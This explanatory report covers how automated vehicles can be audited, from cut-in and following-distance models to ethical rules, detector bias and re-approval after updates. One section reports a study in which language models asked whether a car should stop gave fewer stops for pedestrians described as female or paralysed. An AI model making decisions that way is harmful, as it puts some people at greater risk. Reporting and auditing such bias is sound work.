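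The EU's cut-in rule seems to demand almost superhuman reactions because it starts timing late, when the other vehicle is already 30 centimetres into the lane. The rule applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At 10 metres per second, including those 0.72 seconds adds 7.2 metres, for a total of 18 metres, which is much closer to the careful driver's 21. An auditor who compares reaction times needs to check when each measurement starts.

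The EU also requires cars to meet its cut-in limits whatever the weather, so a car that can't brake at 6 metres per second squared on a wet road may have to drive more slowly there. But these figures are defaults, and a manufacturer may depart from them if it documents its assumptions, shows that the car is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from the road.

### Drivers who brake early

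The other model in Regulation No. 157, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is meant to copy defensive driving. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes it as braking early and comfortably to avoid braking harshly later. "Fuzzy" means it treats danger as a matter of degree. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its main assumptions as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared, and maximum braking at 6 metres per second squared.

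Suppose a car moves into the lane 20 metres ahead, and both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A rule based only on the time to a collision requires no braking, because cars at the same speed aren't on course to collide. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes at about 2.6 metres per second squared, which seems closer to what a careful person would do. At these speeds, it starts braking when the gap falls below about 27 metres and reaches 4 metres per second squared at about 16 metres. However, the model doesn't brake until the other car is moving sideways towards its lane, so it can't represent a driver who slows down after noticing that someone ahead looks lost.

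Waymo's model of an attentive driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time starts when events begin to differ from what an attentive driver would expect, and is shorter when evidence of danger builds up quickly. The model therefore responds faster to a child who sprints into the road than to a car ahead that gradually slows down. Waymo estimates these times from recordings of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The model's braking and steering also imitate human responses instead of following a fixed legal figure.

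NIEON's approach is more realistic than giving every driver the same delay, but harder to audit. Anyone can recalculate the table above with a calculator, whereas an auditor checking NIEON would need the recordings, the rules for deciding when each conflict began, and the software.

NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because it models a driver who always pays attention, and no real driver does. But Koopman calls it simplistic because it covers only responses to a conflict that is already observable. A good driver slows down near a crowd of children before any of them steps off the pavement. If the automated car arrives too fast and a tester starts the model at the same speed, both may hit a child, in which case the car will pass the test.

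A car can also be too careful. In the University of Michigan's test, Autoware had no collisions in 108 cut-ins, but Liu and colleagues rated its driving as "ultra-conservative" in 98 of them. In 98 runs, it started braking the instant the test case began, sooner than any of the model drivers. In 17 low-risk runs, decelerating at less than 1 metre per second squared would have been enough, but Autoware braked far harder. On a real road, the driver behind might not have been able to stop. A test that counts only collisions with the vehicle in front would not penalise this, so an auditor also needs an upper limit on unnecessary braking.

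### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017, sets a safe following distance from worst-case assumptions. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The safe distance is the shortest gap that still avoids a collision:

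*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* the speed of the car in front.
- *ρ* is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *c* is the most the car in front might brake.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second when the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until then, so it covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

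If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², it stops within 21.3 metres of starting to brake, and the safe distance falls to about 15.0 metres. A car following at 20 metres therefore fails the test if we assume braking at 4 m/s² but passes if we assume 6 m/s². The formula is the same in both cases, so the chosen parameters determine how strict the test is.

Assuming stronger braking makes the test easier to pass, because a car that can guarantee hard braking needs less room. A developer that wants its cars to fit into dense traffic therefore has a reason to assume a high figure. The auditor should check whether the car can brake that hard with worn tyres and a full load, and whether its software will command it to.

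Rain affects both cars, so the difference in their braking matters more than how hard either one can brake. The formula gives 9.7 metres if both can brake at 8 m/s², and 11.6 metres if both can manage only 4 m/s². The long distance of 25.7 metres comes mainly from assuming that the car in front has much better brakes than the one behind. This can happen when a loaded van follows a sports car, but a developer who assumed it for every vehicle would leave gaps that other drivers keep moving into.

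*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* notes that RSS ensures safety only if its assumptions hold. In 2022, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists assumptions a developer's safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. It doesn't prescribe their values, so an auditor can use it to check that a developer has stated its assumptions, but not to judge whether they are reasonable.

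### Traffic law as logic

RSS turns one vague legal phrase, "a safe distance", into a calculation. Researchers have tried to do the same for much more of traffic law, using temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. A rule about passing cyclists might read:

G(*beside* → *gap* ≥ 1.5)

"G" means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". So at every moment when the car is beside a cyclist, the gap must be at least 1.5 metres. A computer can check every recorded trip against this rule and measure by how much the car broke it. If the smallest gap was 1.2 metres, the car was 0.3 metres short.

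Translating the law into a test takes judgement, because much of it uses words such as "reasonable" and "where necessary", which somebody has to turn into numbers. The rules also differ between countries and contain exceptions. In Britain, for instance, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear.

Rules can also conflict, even on an ordinary street. Suppose a cyclist takes up the first metre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the car behind is 2 metres wide. To leave a gap of 1.5 metres, the car needs 4.5 metres, so it must cross the line in the middle of the road by a metre. If that line is solid and no exception applies, each of its options breaks a rule:

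| What the car does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Stays behind the cyclist | Don't hold up traffic unnecessarily |
| Passes within its lane | Leave the cyclist 1.5 metres (it leaves 0.5) |
| Crosses the line to pass | Don't cross a solid line |

One solution is to rank the rules by importance and have the car choose the option whose most serious violation ranks lowest. If the cyclist's space comes first, the solid line second and traffic flow third, the car stays behind the cyclist. If traffic flow ranks above the solid line, the car crosses the line. The ranking determines the outcome, much as the braking figure does in RSS.

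A strict ranking is easy to audit but can produce silly results, because no benefit to a lower-ranked goal, however large, can justify breaking a higher-ranked rule. If the solid line ranks above traffic flow, the car would follow the cyclist for ten miles even with the opposite lane empty. Developers can instead give each rule a weight, so that a long enough delay justifies crossing the line. But then an auditor has to examine the weights, and somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay justify one illegal manoeuvre.

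### What 18 experts would do about the cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues presented almost exactly this case to 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry. The specialists watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but no legal passing zone is in sight.

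The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. Only one, the sole specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the lines and pass, arguing that a slow car disrupts traffic and frustrates passengers, and that cyclists find a car close behind them stressful.

Experts cited safety to support opposite actions. One said the car would stay back because overtaking is risky, and another said it should pass because holding up traffic is risky. So even if a developer ranks safety first, somebody still has to estimate the risk of each option to decide what the car should do.

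The study is weak evidence that experts favour breaking the rule. It had only 18 participants, and the researchers did not ask all of them for a recommendation at this point in the interview. The paper also counts one expert among those who would pass the cyclist, but elsewhere describes that expert as favouring strict rule-following on principle. Five of the experts expected a human driver to take over and pass. Nobody can do that in a driverless car, so it might wait behind the cyclist for much longer.

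Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should obey the law by default. It may depart from the law in limited ways for comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is "fully maintained". That condition is hard to test, because driving on the wrong side of the road nearly always adds some risk. An auditor would need a limit, such as the minimum distance ahead that the opposite lane must be visibly clear.

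Such a limit matters more for software than for a person, because every car in the fleet will make the same choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3,000 cars each pass one cyclist this way every day, and one pass in a million ends in a head-on crash. A single driver could do this for a lifetime without harm, but the fleet would have a head-on crash about once a year.

Koopman would also allow justified departures from the rules where a reasonable human driver would make them. But the EU's 2022 regulation requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in, so a car approved under it has to stay behind the cyclist unless national law makes an exception.

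The data the EU requires is of little help to an auditor who wants to know how often a fleet crosses lane lines. The car must record each intentional crossing, but needs to keep the entry only if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. The records would therefore leave out nearly all the crossings that went smoothly, and the auditor would have to ask the company for the full count.

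## Can rules about whose life counts be tested?

Deciding whether to overtake a cyclist mostly means weighing convenience against a small risk. Ethical codes for automated driving also cover harsher cases, where the car can't avoid endangering somebody and its software affects who that is.

Germany appointed an Ethics Commission in 2016 to write rules for automated driving. Its members included former constitutional judges, ethicists and religious representatives (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022, *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*). The commission's 2017 report put human life above animals and property. It prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. It also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Those two positions are hard to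 combine, because a car programmed to injure fewer people will sometimes endanger one person to spare several.

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) explains that the group treated dilemmas as extreme cases of the risk management that cars do all the time. ISO 39003, a 2023 international standard, lists ethical considerations for people who design autonomous vehicles. It doesn't prescribe what the car should decide, so an auditor can't use it to pass or fail a car.

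### The ban in German and EU law

Germany made part of the Commission's work binding in July 2021. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, and human life comes first.
- If it can't avoid a risk to human life whatever it does, it doesn't weigh people by their personal characteristics.

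The Act doesn't define what counts as a personal characteristic. Age and ethnicity presumably do, but Kriebitz and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether crossing the road illegally does. They also want a clear statement on whether a car may take into account how many people it would hit. They think the Act probably follows the Commission and the German Constitutional Court in not allowing lives to be offset against each other.

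The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles contains nearly the same ban. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The car also may not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside. This rules out giving priority to the car's occupants, a policy that a Mercedes representative once announced.

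Under another clause, the car's strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. Pedestrians are more vulnerable than passengers, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a 30-year-old one. If "vulnerability" includes frailty, the clause is in tension with the ban. It is safer to read the word as referring to how people travel, such as on foot or by bicycle, but the regulation doesn't make this clear.

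The ban is also narrow. It applies only when every option endangers somebody's life, and it covers what the system "provides for", which most naturally means its design. A car that slows down more for children than for adults doesn't break it. The same regulation even requires developers of automated valet parking to take special care to avoid children and prams. A car that hits more children because its cameras overlook them probably doesn't break the ban either, though it may well break another rule.

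### What proof will an authority accept?

The EU's official guide to the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), goes through the performance requirements section by section, but its entry for the section with the ban reads "No guidance included". Eleven of the 12 sections have this entry, so it doesn't reflect a special reluctance to discuss ethics. The European Commission's 2026 amendment left the ban unchanged.

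An assessor therefore has to use the regulation's general methods of documents, spot checks and tests. The manufacturer must list every input to the system and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour. It must also let the authority inspect its confidential safety analysis, which has to cover how the system makes decisions. The authority may test any requirement, but the collision-avoidance tests on the minimum list use targets such as a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, and none of them makes the car choose between two people.

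### Auditing the ban step by step

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car complies, and an auditor starts by searching the inputs and the code for age, sex and ethnicity. If the search finds nothing, that is decent evidence that no engineer wrote an explicit preference into the software. But the inputs include camera images, and a neural network can respond to a person's apparent age without having a variable for it.

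Even in ordinary code, a harmless quantity can stand in for age. Engineers often estimate injury from the sudden change in a person's speed when a car hits them. For a person standing still, that change is

impact speed × car's mass / (car's mass + person's mass)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 38.1 km/h for a 75 kg adult and 39.3 km/h for a 25 kg child. A planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would therefore treat hitting the child as slightly worse, even if its developers hadn't programmed it to consider age. One could call this physics or a weighting by personal characteristics. A developer can avoid the question by giving every pedestrian the same mass, but this makes the estimate of harm a little less accurate.

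The auditor may also find that the detector labels some people as children. The car can legitimately use this label to predict movement, since children are more likely to run into the road, but not to choose whom to hit. The auditor therefore has to trace how the car uses the label, and in a single end-to-end network nobody can separate the two uses.

The next step is to test the car's behaviour in a simulator. The tester puts an adult on one side of the road and a child on the other, makes it impossible to stop, and records which one the car hits. The tester then swaps the two, in case the car tends to steer left. Suppose the car hits the child in 60 of 100 runs. If age made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, so even this result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

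Such tests are rare and hard to make realistic. A competent car would normally have slowed down earlier, so the tester has to force it into the situation, for example by starting it at an absurdly high speed. Its behaviour in the test may not predict what it would do in a real emergency.

Finally, the auditor has to check whether the car detects everyone equally well. Suppose a detector needs a person to appear a certain number of pixels tall, and at night it detects a 1.75-metre adult from 40 metres away. It would then detect a 1.05-metre child from only 24 metres (both distances are invented). At 60 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 28.2 metres to stop. Even though the planner applies the same rule to both people and receives no information about age, the car stops for the adult but hits the child at about 28 km/h.

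This car would fail a different part of the EU regulation, which requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid any unobstructed pedestrian crossing at walking pace. An ordinary safety test can therefore catch a problem that the ethical clause misses, as long as the tester uses a small enough dummy. The minimum list specifies only a "pedestrian target", but it allows testers to take guidance from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, whose scenarios include a child.

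For valet parking, the 2026 amendment requires tests with the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. This is useful, but the manufacturer specifies the object, so an auditor should ask whether it is as small as a toddler.

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Search of code and inputs | Nobody wrote an explicit preference | Stand-ins such as mass, and anything a network learned |
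| Tests that swap the people | The choice doesn't depend on the person in those scenes | Other scenes and real emergencies |
| Detection rates by group | Whether the software overlooks some people more often | Whether this leads to crashes |
| Road injuries by group | Whether some people come off worse | The cause, and how often the cars met each group |

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

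*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough published comparison. The team ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two people independently labelled each clearly visible pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The team then calculated each detector's miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians it failed to find.

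All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The table shows four of them, along with the average for all eight:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

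The miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children, which made them about 85% more likely to be missed. People often misquote this result as a miss rate "20% higher" for children.

The table also shows why an auditor shouldn't judge a detector by its gap alone. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight but misses nearly twice as many children as Cascade RCNN. A city that chose CSP for being fairer would put more children and many more adults at risk.

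Children's size probably explains much of the difference in detection rates between children and adults. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to take up less of the image. An auditor could check this by comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, children on the road would still be in the same danger, but a sharper camera might help more than adding photographs of children to the training data.

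The finding about age has held up well. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that an earlier set of algorithms was clearly worse at detecting children. In the newer study, the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reported that standard detectors were more precise for people with lighter skin. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues, from August 2023, also found a disadvantage of about 7.5 percentage points for people with darker skin, a figure that news reports repeated widely. But in the 2024 revision, the average miss rates are nearly equal, at 30.2% for light skin and 29.7% for dark skin. Three of the eight detectors missed significantly more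 light-skinned people, and none missed significantly more dark-skinned people.

The revised version of the paper replaced the first version's result, so citations of the first version are out of date. The revised result isn't strong evidence of equal treatment everywhere. It comes from one American collection with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, because the European collections had too few to compare.

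Sex made little difference overall. On average, the detectors missed 20.3% of men and 21.5% of women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

These miss rates don't apply directly to robotaxis. The detectors are research models that process one photograph at a time, whereas a robotaxi's cameras capture many successive images of a pedestrian, and the car may also have lidar and radar. A pedestrian also counted as missed if the detector's box overlapped too little with the correct one. But the researchers left out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, and a detector is likely to miss someone like a small child behind a parked car. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to pedestrians' poses and to pedestrians who are partly hidden.

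Labelled data are hard to get. Of 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, only 591 were children, and the night-time percentages imply that just 71 of those children were in the night-time data. With so few, a typical detector's night-time miss rate for children is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Auditing a better detector takes even more data. Suppose a detector misses 1% of adults and 2% of children. To have an 80% chance of showing this difference at 95% confidence, an auditor would need data on about 1,600 children. If children were as rare as in these collections, staff would have to label more than 50,000 pedestrians. They would also have to guess strangers' age, sex or ethnicity from photographs, which raises privacy problems and produces errors. It may be easier to test how well a car detects children by using dummies of different sizes on a test track. Dummies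 can also be used to test for differences by skin tone, but only if their surface looks like real skin to each sensor.

### Who gets to cross?

A self-driving car can treat people differently even when it detects them all. In American studies, human drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited about 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians. Some developers now help cars make decisions with general-purpose language models, which learn from human writing.

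Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), using 3,157 written traffic scenes, each with a pedestrian about to cross. They added a description of the pedestrian, such as their sex or a disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the text didn't mention the pedestrian's sex, but in 61% when it said the pedestrian was female. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. The other three models stopped almost every time for most groups. Most of GPT-4o's differences between groups were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point. With thousands of scenes, a difference can be statistically significant even if it has little practical importance.

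The result for paralysed pedestrians may partly reflect a confusing description, since a paralysed person is unlikely to be about to walk across. The result for women is harder to explain without bias. In either case, a car shouldn't depend on a model whose output changes because of one irrelevant word.

Images are harder to test, because nobody has photographs of the same street at the same moment with a different person in it. So the researchers asked vision models separate questions about each image, and kept the images where a model answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop for this to be safe. In these images, the model's decision to stop often varied with its guess about the person's age, sex or ethnicity. But this is weaker evidence than the text test, because the guess may depend on other things in the picture, such as how far away the person is.

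These were general-purpose models, most of them small, and not commercial driving systems, but the method would suit an audit. It also covers behaviour outside the German and EU bans, since a pedestrian left waiting at the kerb isn't in an unavoidable life-or-death situation. Repeated thousands of times, the delay is unfair in itself, and it may lead people to take more dangerous chances when crossing.

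### Sharing out risk in ordinary traffic

Whenever a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, its position in the lane shifts risk from one side to the other. This matters even when no crash follows, because over millions of trips, small differences in distance will determine who gets hurt more often.

Geisslinger and colleagues wrote a planner that makes these choices explicit. At each moment, it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to every road user on each one. Risk means the chance of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex.

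The planner then sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no alternative. For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest total cost, which covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part of the cost is

*J* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*

- *B* is the average risk to all road users, which a utilitarian would want to minimise.
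- *E* is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it penalises inequality.
- *M* is based on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off.
- *R* reduces the car's concern for people who are themselves responsible for the danger.
- The *w*s are weights that set how much each principle counts.

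To see what the weights do, suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a wall. It can drive close to the cyclist or close to the wall. (The figures are invented, in units of one in a million.)

| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 5 | 4 |
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 4 |
| Average risk | 3 | 4 |
| Difference in risk | 4 | 0 |

If only the average risk counts, the car drives close to the cyclist. If the weight on equality is more than a quarter of the weight on the average, the car moves towards the wall, which raises the total risk but shares it equally. Engineers can measure the risks, but somebody has to decide how much extra total harm is worth accepting for a fairer distribution.

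Developers also choose which principles to include. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the average, equality and worst-harm terms in its "ethical" mode, but not responsibility. It compares this with a "selfish" mode that counts only the risk to the car itself. An auditor could compare a commercial planner with a selfish one in the same way. If their paths looked much alike, it would be hard to believe that the developer gave equal weight to people outside the car.

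The most troubling term is responsibility, which discounts the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule. This might discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. But the planner doesn't use age, so it would assign a five-year-old who chases a ball into the road the same responsibility as an adult. Making an exception for children would require it to use age. That would be permissible in ordinary driving, but in an unavoidable crash it would look much like a forbidden weighting.

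The formulas in the 2022 text also seem to contain a mistake. *B* divides the total risk by the number of road users, but *R* doesn't. With three road users, each person's risk counts for one third in *B*. If the car's software rates one of them as half responsible, *R* subtracts half of that person's risk, which is more than *B* added. These two terms alone would therefore favor putting that person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues expressly say the car must never do. This is probably a slip in the notation, but it is a good reason for an auditor to check the code as well as the principles.

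An auditor can also measure the effect of the weights without seeing them, by checking how much room the car leaves for cyclists, pedestrians and lorries in thousands of recorded passes. This would show roughly who bears the risk. Whether the risk is distributed fairly would still be a matter of judgement, and the law gives no figure.

### Do trolley cases matter?

Much of the public debate has been about the "trolley problem", in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Many engineers consider this a distraction. Real cars can rarely determine whether a crash is certain, how many people it would kill or who they are. A car with enough time to calculate all that would usually have time to brake. These engineers think developers should concentrate on reducing ordinary crashes and sharing ordinary risk fairly.

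Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the law should deal with dilemmas even if they are very unlikely, because they will still occur when millions of cars are on the road. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas a developer decides calmly and in advance. Kirchmair also argues that the state has a duty under human rights law to protect life, so it can't leave such decisions to manufacturers or car owners.

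Kirchmair also criticizes how people use the old examples. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon away from a passenger train, killing three workers. Both wanted to know whether to punish a person afterwards. Designing a rule for a whole fleet is a different matter, because society may forgive a panicked driver for something it would never let a company plan. Kirchmair is also doubtful about surveys that ask the public what a car should do.

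The numbers partly support both sides. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. If a true dilemma came up once every billion miles, which is only a guess, there would be about 3,000 a year in fully automated traffic, which is too many to ignore. But in most of them, a better decision would change who gets hurt without preventing the harm, while a 10% cut in ordinary fatal crashes would save about 4,000 lives a year.

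Trolley cases are useful for finding gaps in the rules, though they make poor driving tests. One gap is whether a car may consider how many people are at risk. A planner that minimises total risk will accept a slightly higher risk to one pedestrian to reduce the risk to three others, and it may do so many times a day. If German law forbids offsetting lives even at these tiny probabilities, the average-risk term in Geisslinger's planner could be illegal, but if it forbids this only when death is certain, the ban will hardly ever apply. The Commission's remark about reducing injuries in general suggests that it would allow these everyday trade-offs, but the Act doesn't define the limit. Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life might even require offsetting lives in some cases, and concludes that the Act avoids too many questions to serve as a model for other countries.

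### Checking for consistency

A tester who doesn't know the right decision can still check whether a car's decisions are consistent, using what software engineers call metamorphic testing. The tester changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output changes as it should, or stays the same if the change is irrelevant.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply it to unavoidable crashes. They propose four rules:

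- Changing only a person's age, sex, skin tone or height shouldn't change what the car does.
- The car should be less likely to hit a human than an animal.
- If one lane has fewer people in it than the other, the car shouldn't hit more people than are in the emptier lane.
- The car should be more likely to hit someone breaking traffic rules than someone obeying them.

The team tried this on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, starting the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it couldn't stop in time. With a woman ahead and a girl in the lane to the left, the car tended to hit the girl. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

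These results show that the method can produce suspicious cases, but they are very weak evidence of a moral preference. The paper doesn't report how many times the team ran each scene, or what happened when the woman and the girl changed places. The software may have swerved left to avoid whatever was in front of it. If so, it would have hit the woman if she had been in the left lane.

The rules also involve judgements that the test can't check. The German Commission, for example, was reluctant to allow counting people. The rule about traffic offences rests partly on a survey in which 86% of people chose to hit a girl crossing on red instead of an elderly woman crossing on green. But hitting the girl also meant driving straight on, so some people may just have preferred not to swerve.

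Even the rule about equal treatment is too strict outside a crash. A good driver slows down more for a toddler near the kerb than for an adult, but a car that did the same would fail the test. The tester therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. The tester also has to decide how large a difference counts, because two runs of the same scene are seldom identical. Within those limits, swapping one person for another in the same scene is probably the best behavioural test available for the ban, because it doesn't require agreement on whom the car should hit.

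### An ethics case modelled on a safety case

Some researchers want developers to argue for the ethics of a system the way they argue for its safety, with claims, evidence and recorded doubts. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) set out a template in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* and apply it to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. The top claim is that using the service there is ethically acceptable. Separate arguments cover its benefits, its risks and its effects on people's control over their own lives. An argument about justice then addresses whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly on everyone affected, including people who never ride in the cars.

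This covers much more than a ban on weighing lives. It would raise Koopman's worry about a fleet that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and the developer would have to write down and defend the weights in its planner. It also has the weaknesses of a safety case, which may be worse here because engineers can check a claim about braking distance on a test track but have no way to measure whether risk is distributed fairly. Reviewers would also have to decide who represents the pedestrians.

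The template still helps show which claim a developer can support. "The car detects children as well as adults" may be false for any system that relies on cameras, because children are smaller. "The car stops for a child as reliably as for an adult" is easier to achieve, because the developer can lower the speed where children are likely to be. In the night-time example, slowing from 60 to 50 km/h would cut the stopping distance to 20.7 metres, and the car would stop in time for the child it detects at 24 metres. Every passenger's journey would take a little longer, and someone would have to decide on how many streets the delay is acceptable.

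## Does an approval still hold after an update, a new city or a change in human help?

Every result so far, whether a crash rate, a test score or a detection rate for children, describes particular software in particular conditions, and both keep changing. Waymo's recall filings list a new software release in August 2025, an urgent correction that November, new limits on driving in bad weather in April 2026, a fix for freeway construction zones in June and further changes on 6 November. These are only the changes connected with recalls. The fleet has also grown. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that 2,000 cars used Waymo's fifth-generation system, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars, some with a sixth-generation system.

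Assessors would never finish if they started over after every change, but relying on the old approval would mean missing any fault the change introduced.

### Tracing, retesting and releasing slowly

Assessors usually start with an impact analysis, which traces what a change could affect. In a modular system, they list the software that uses the changed part's output and mark every claim in the safety case that depends on it. Correcting the map of one street affects few claims, but a change to the prediction software affects nearly everything the planner does. In a pure end-to-end network, retraining can alter any behaviour, so the analysis can rule out very little.

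Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update that sometimes caused cars waiting for a school bus to drive on while its stop arm was still out. American school buses extend this arm and flash red lights while children get on or off, and other drivers have to stop and wait. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The update, released on 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way and moved it forward.

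The assessor also reruns earlier tests on the new version, which engineers call regression testing. The assessor needs to compare the two versions case by case, because the total number of failures can fall even when the update causes new ones. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 cases and the new one fails 80. If the old version passed 50 of those 80, the update has fixed 70 failures and added 50.

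The tests must also run long enough. The school bus fault could appear after the car had stopped, so a test that ended when the car stopped could have missed it.

A staged release puts the new version on a few cars before the rest. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September, so there was no known warning in the early weeks. Suppose a fault appears once in 500 encounters with a stopped school bus. A stage with 100 such encounters has only an 18% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500. An assessor should ask how many relevant encounters each stage included, since a million miles at night would include hardly any school buses.

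### Carrying over the old record

Discarding all the miles driven before a change would waste good evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, as summarised by Salako and Muhammad, use conservative Bayesian inference to treat a system's safe operation beforehand as evidence of its safety after the change. Related work also includes the assessor's earlier confidence that the system has no faults, which helps most when the new version has driven few miles.

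The argument from the old record needs an assumption of improvement, the simplest being that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets a safety target. If the new version is certainly no worse, the assessor can be at least 95% confident that it meets the target too. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that it is no worse, and the two doubts are independent, that minimum falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%.

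These doubts add up over many updates. An assessor who is 99% confident that each of 50 updates made nothing worse can be only about 61% confident that all 50 were harmless, again assuming independence. Combined with the original 95%, that gives about 57% confidence in the latest version. This is a minimum, since a slightly worse version might still meet the target, but it is too low to justify keeping an approval.

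New miles can restore some of the confidence lost after an update. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old version causes deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The assessor can then be about 89% confident that the new version meets the same target. Under the conservative method, this assessor would need about 86 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the new version is no worse than a human driver. An assessor who ignored the old record and started at 50% confidence would need 300 million. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, even 86 million miles takes about five months, and the software will probably have changed again by then.

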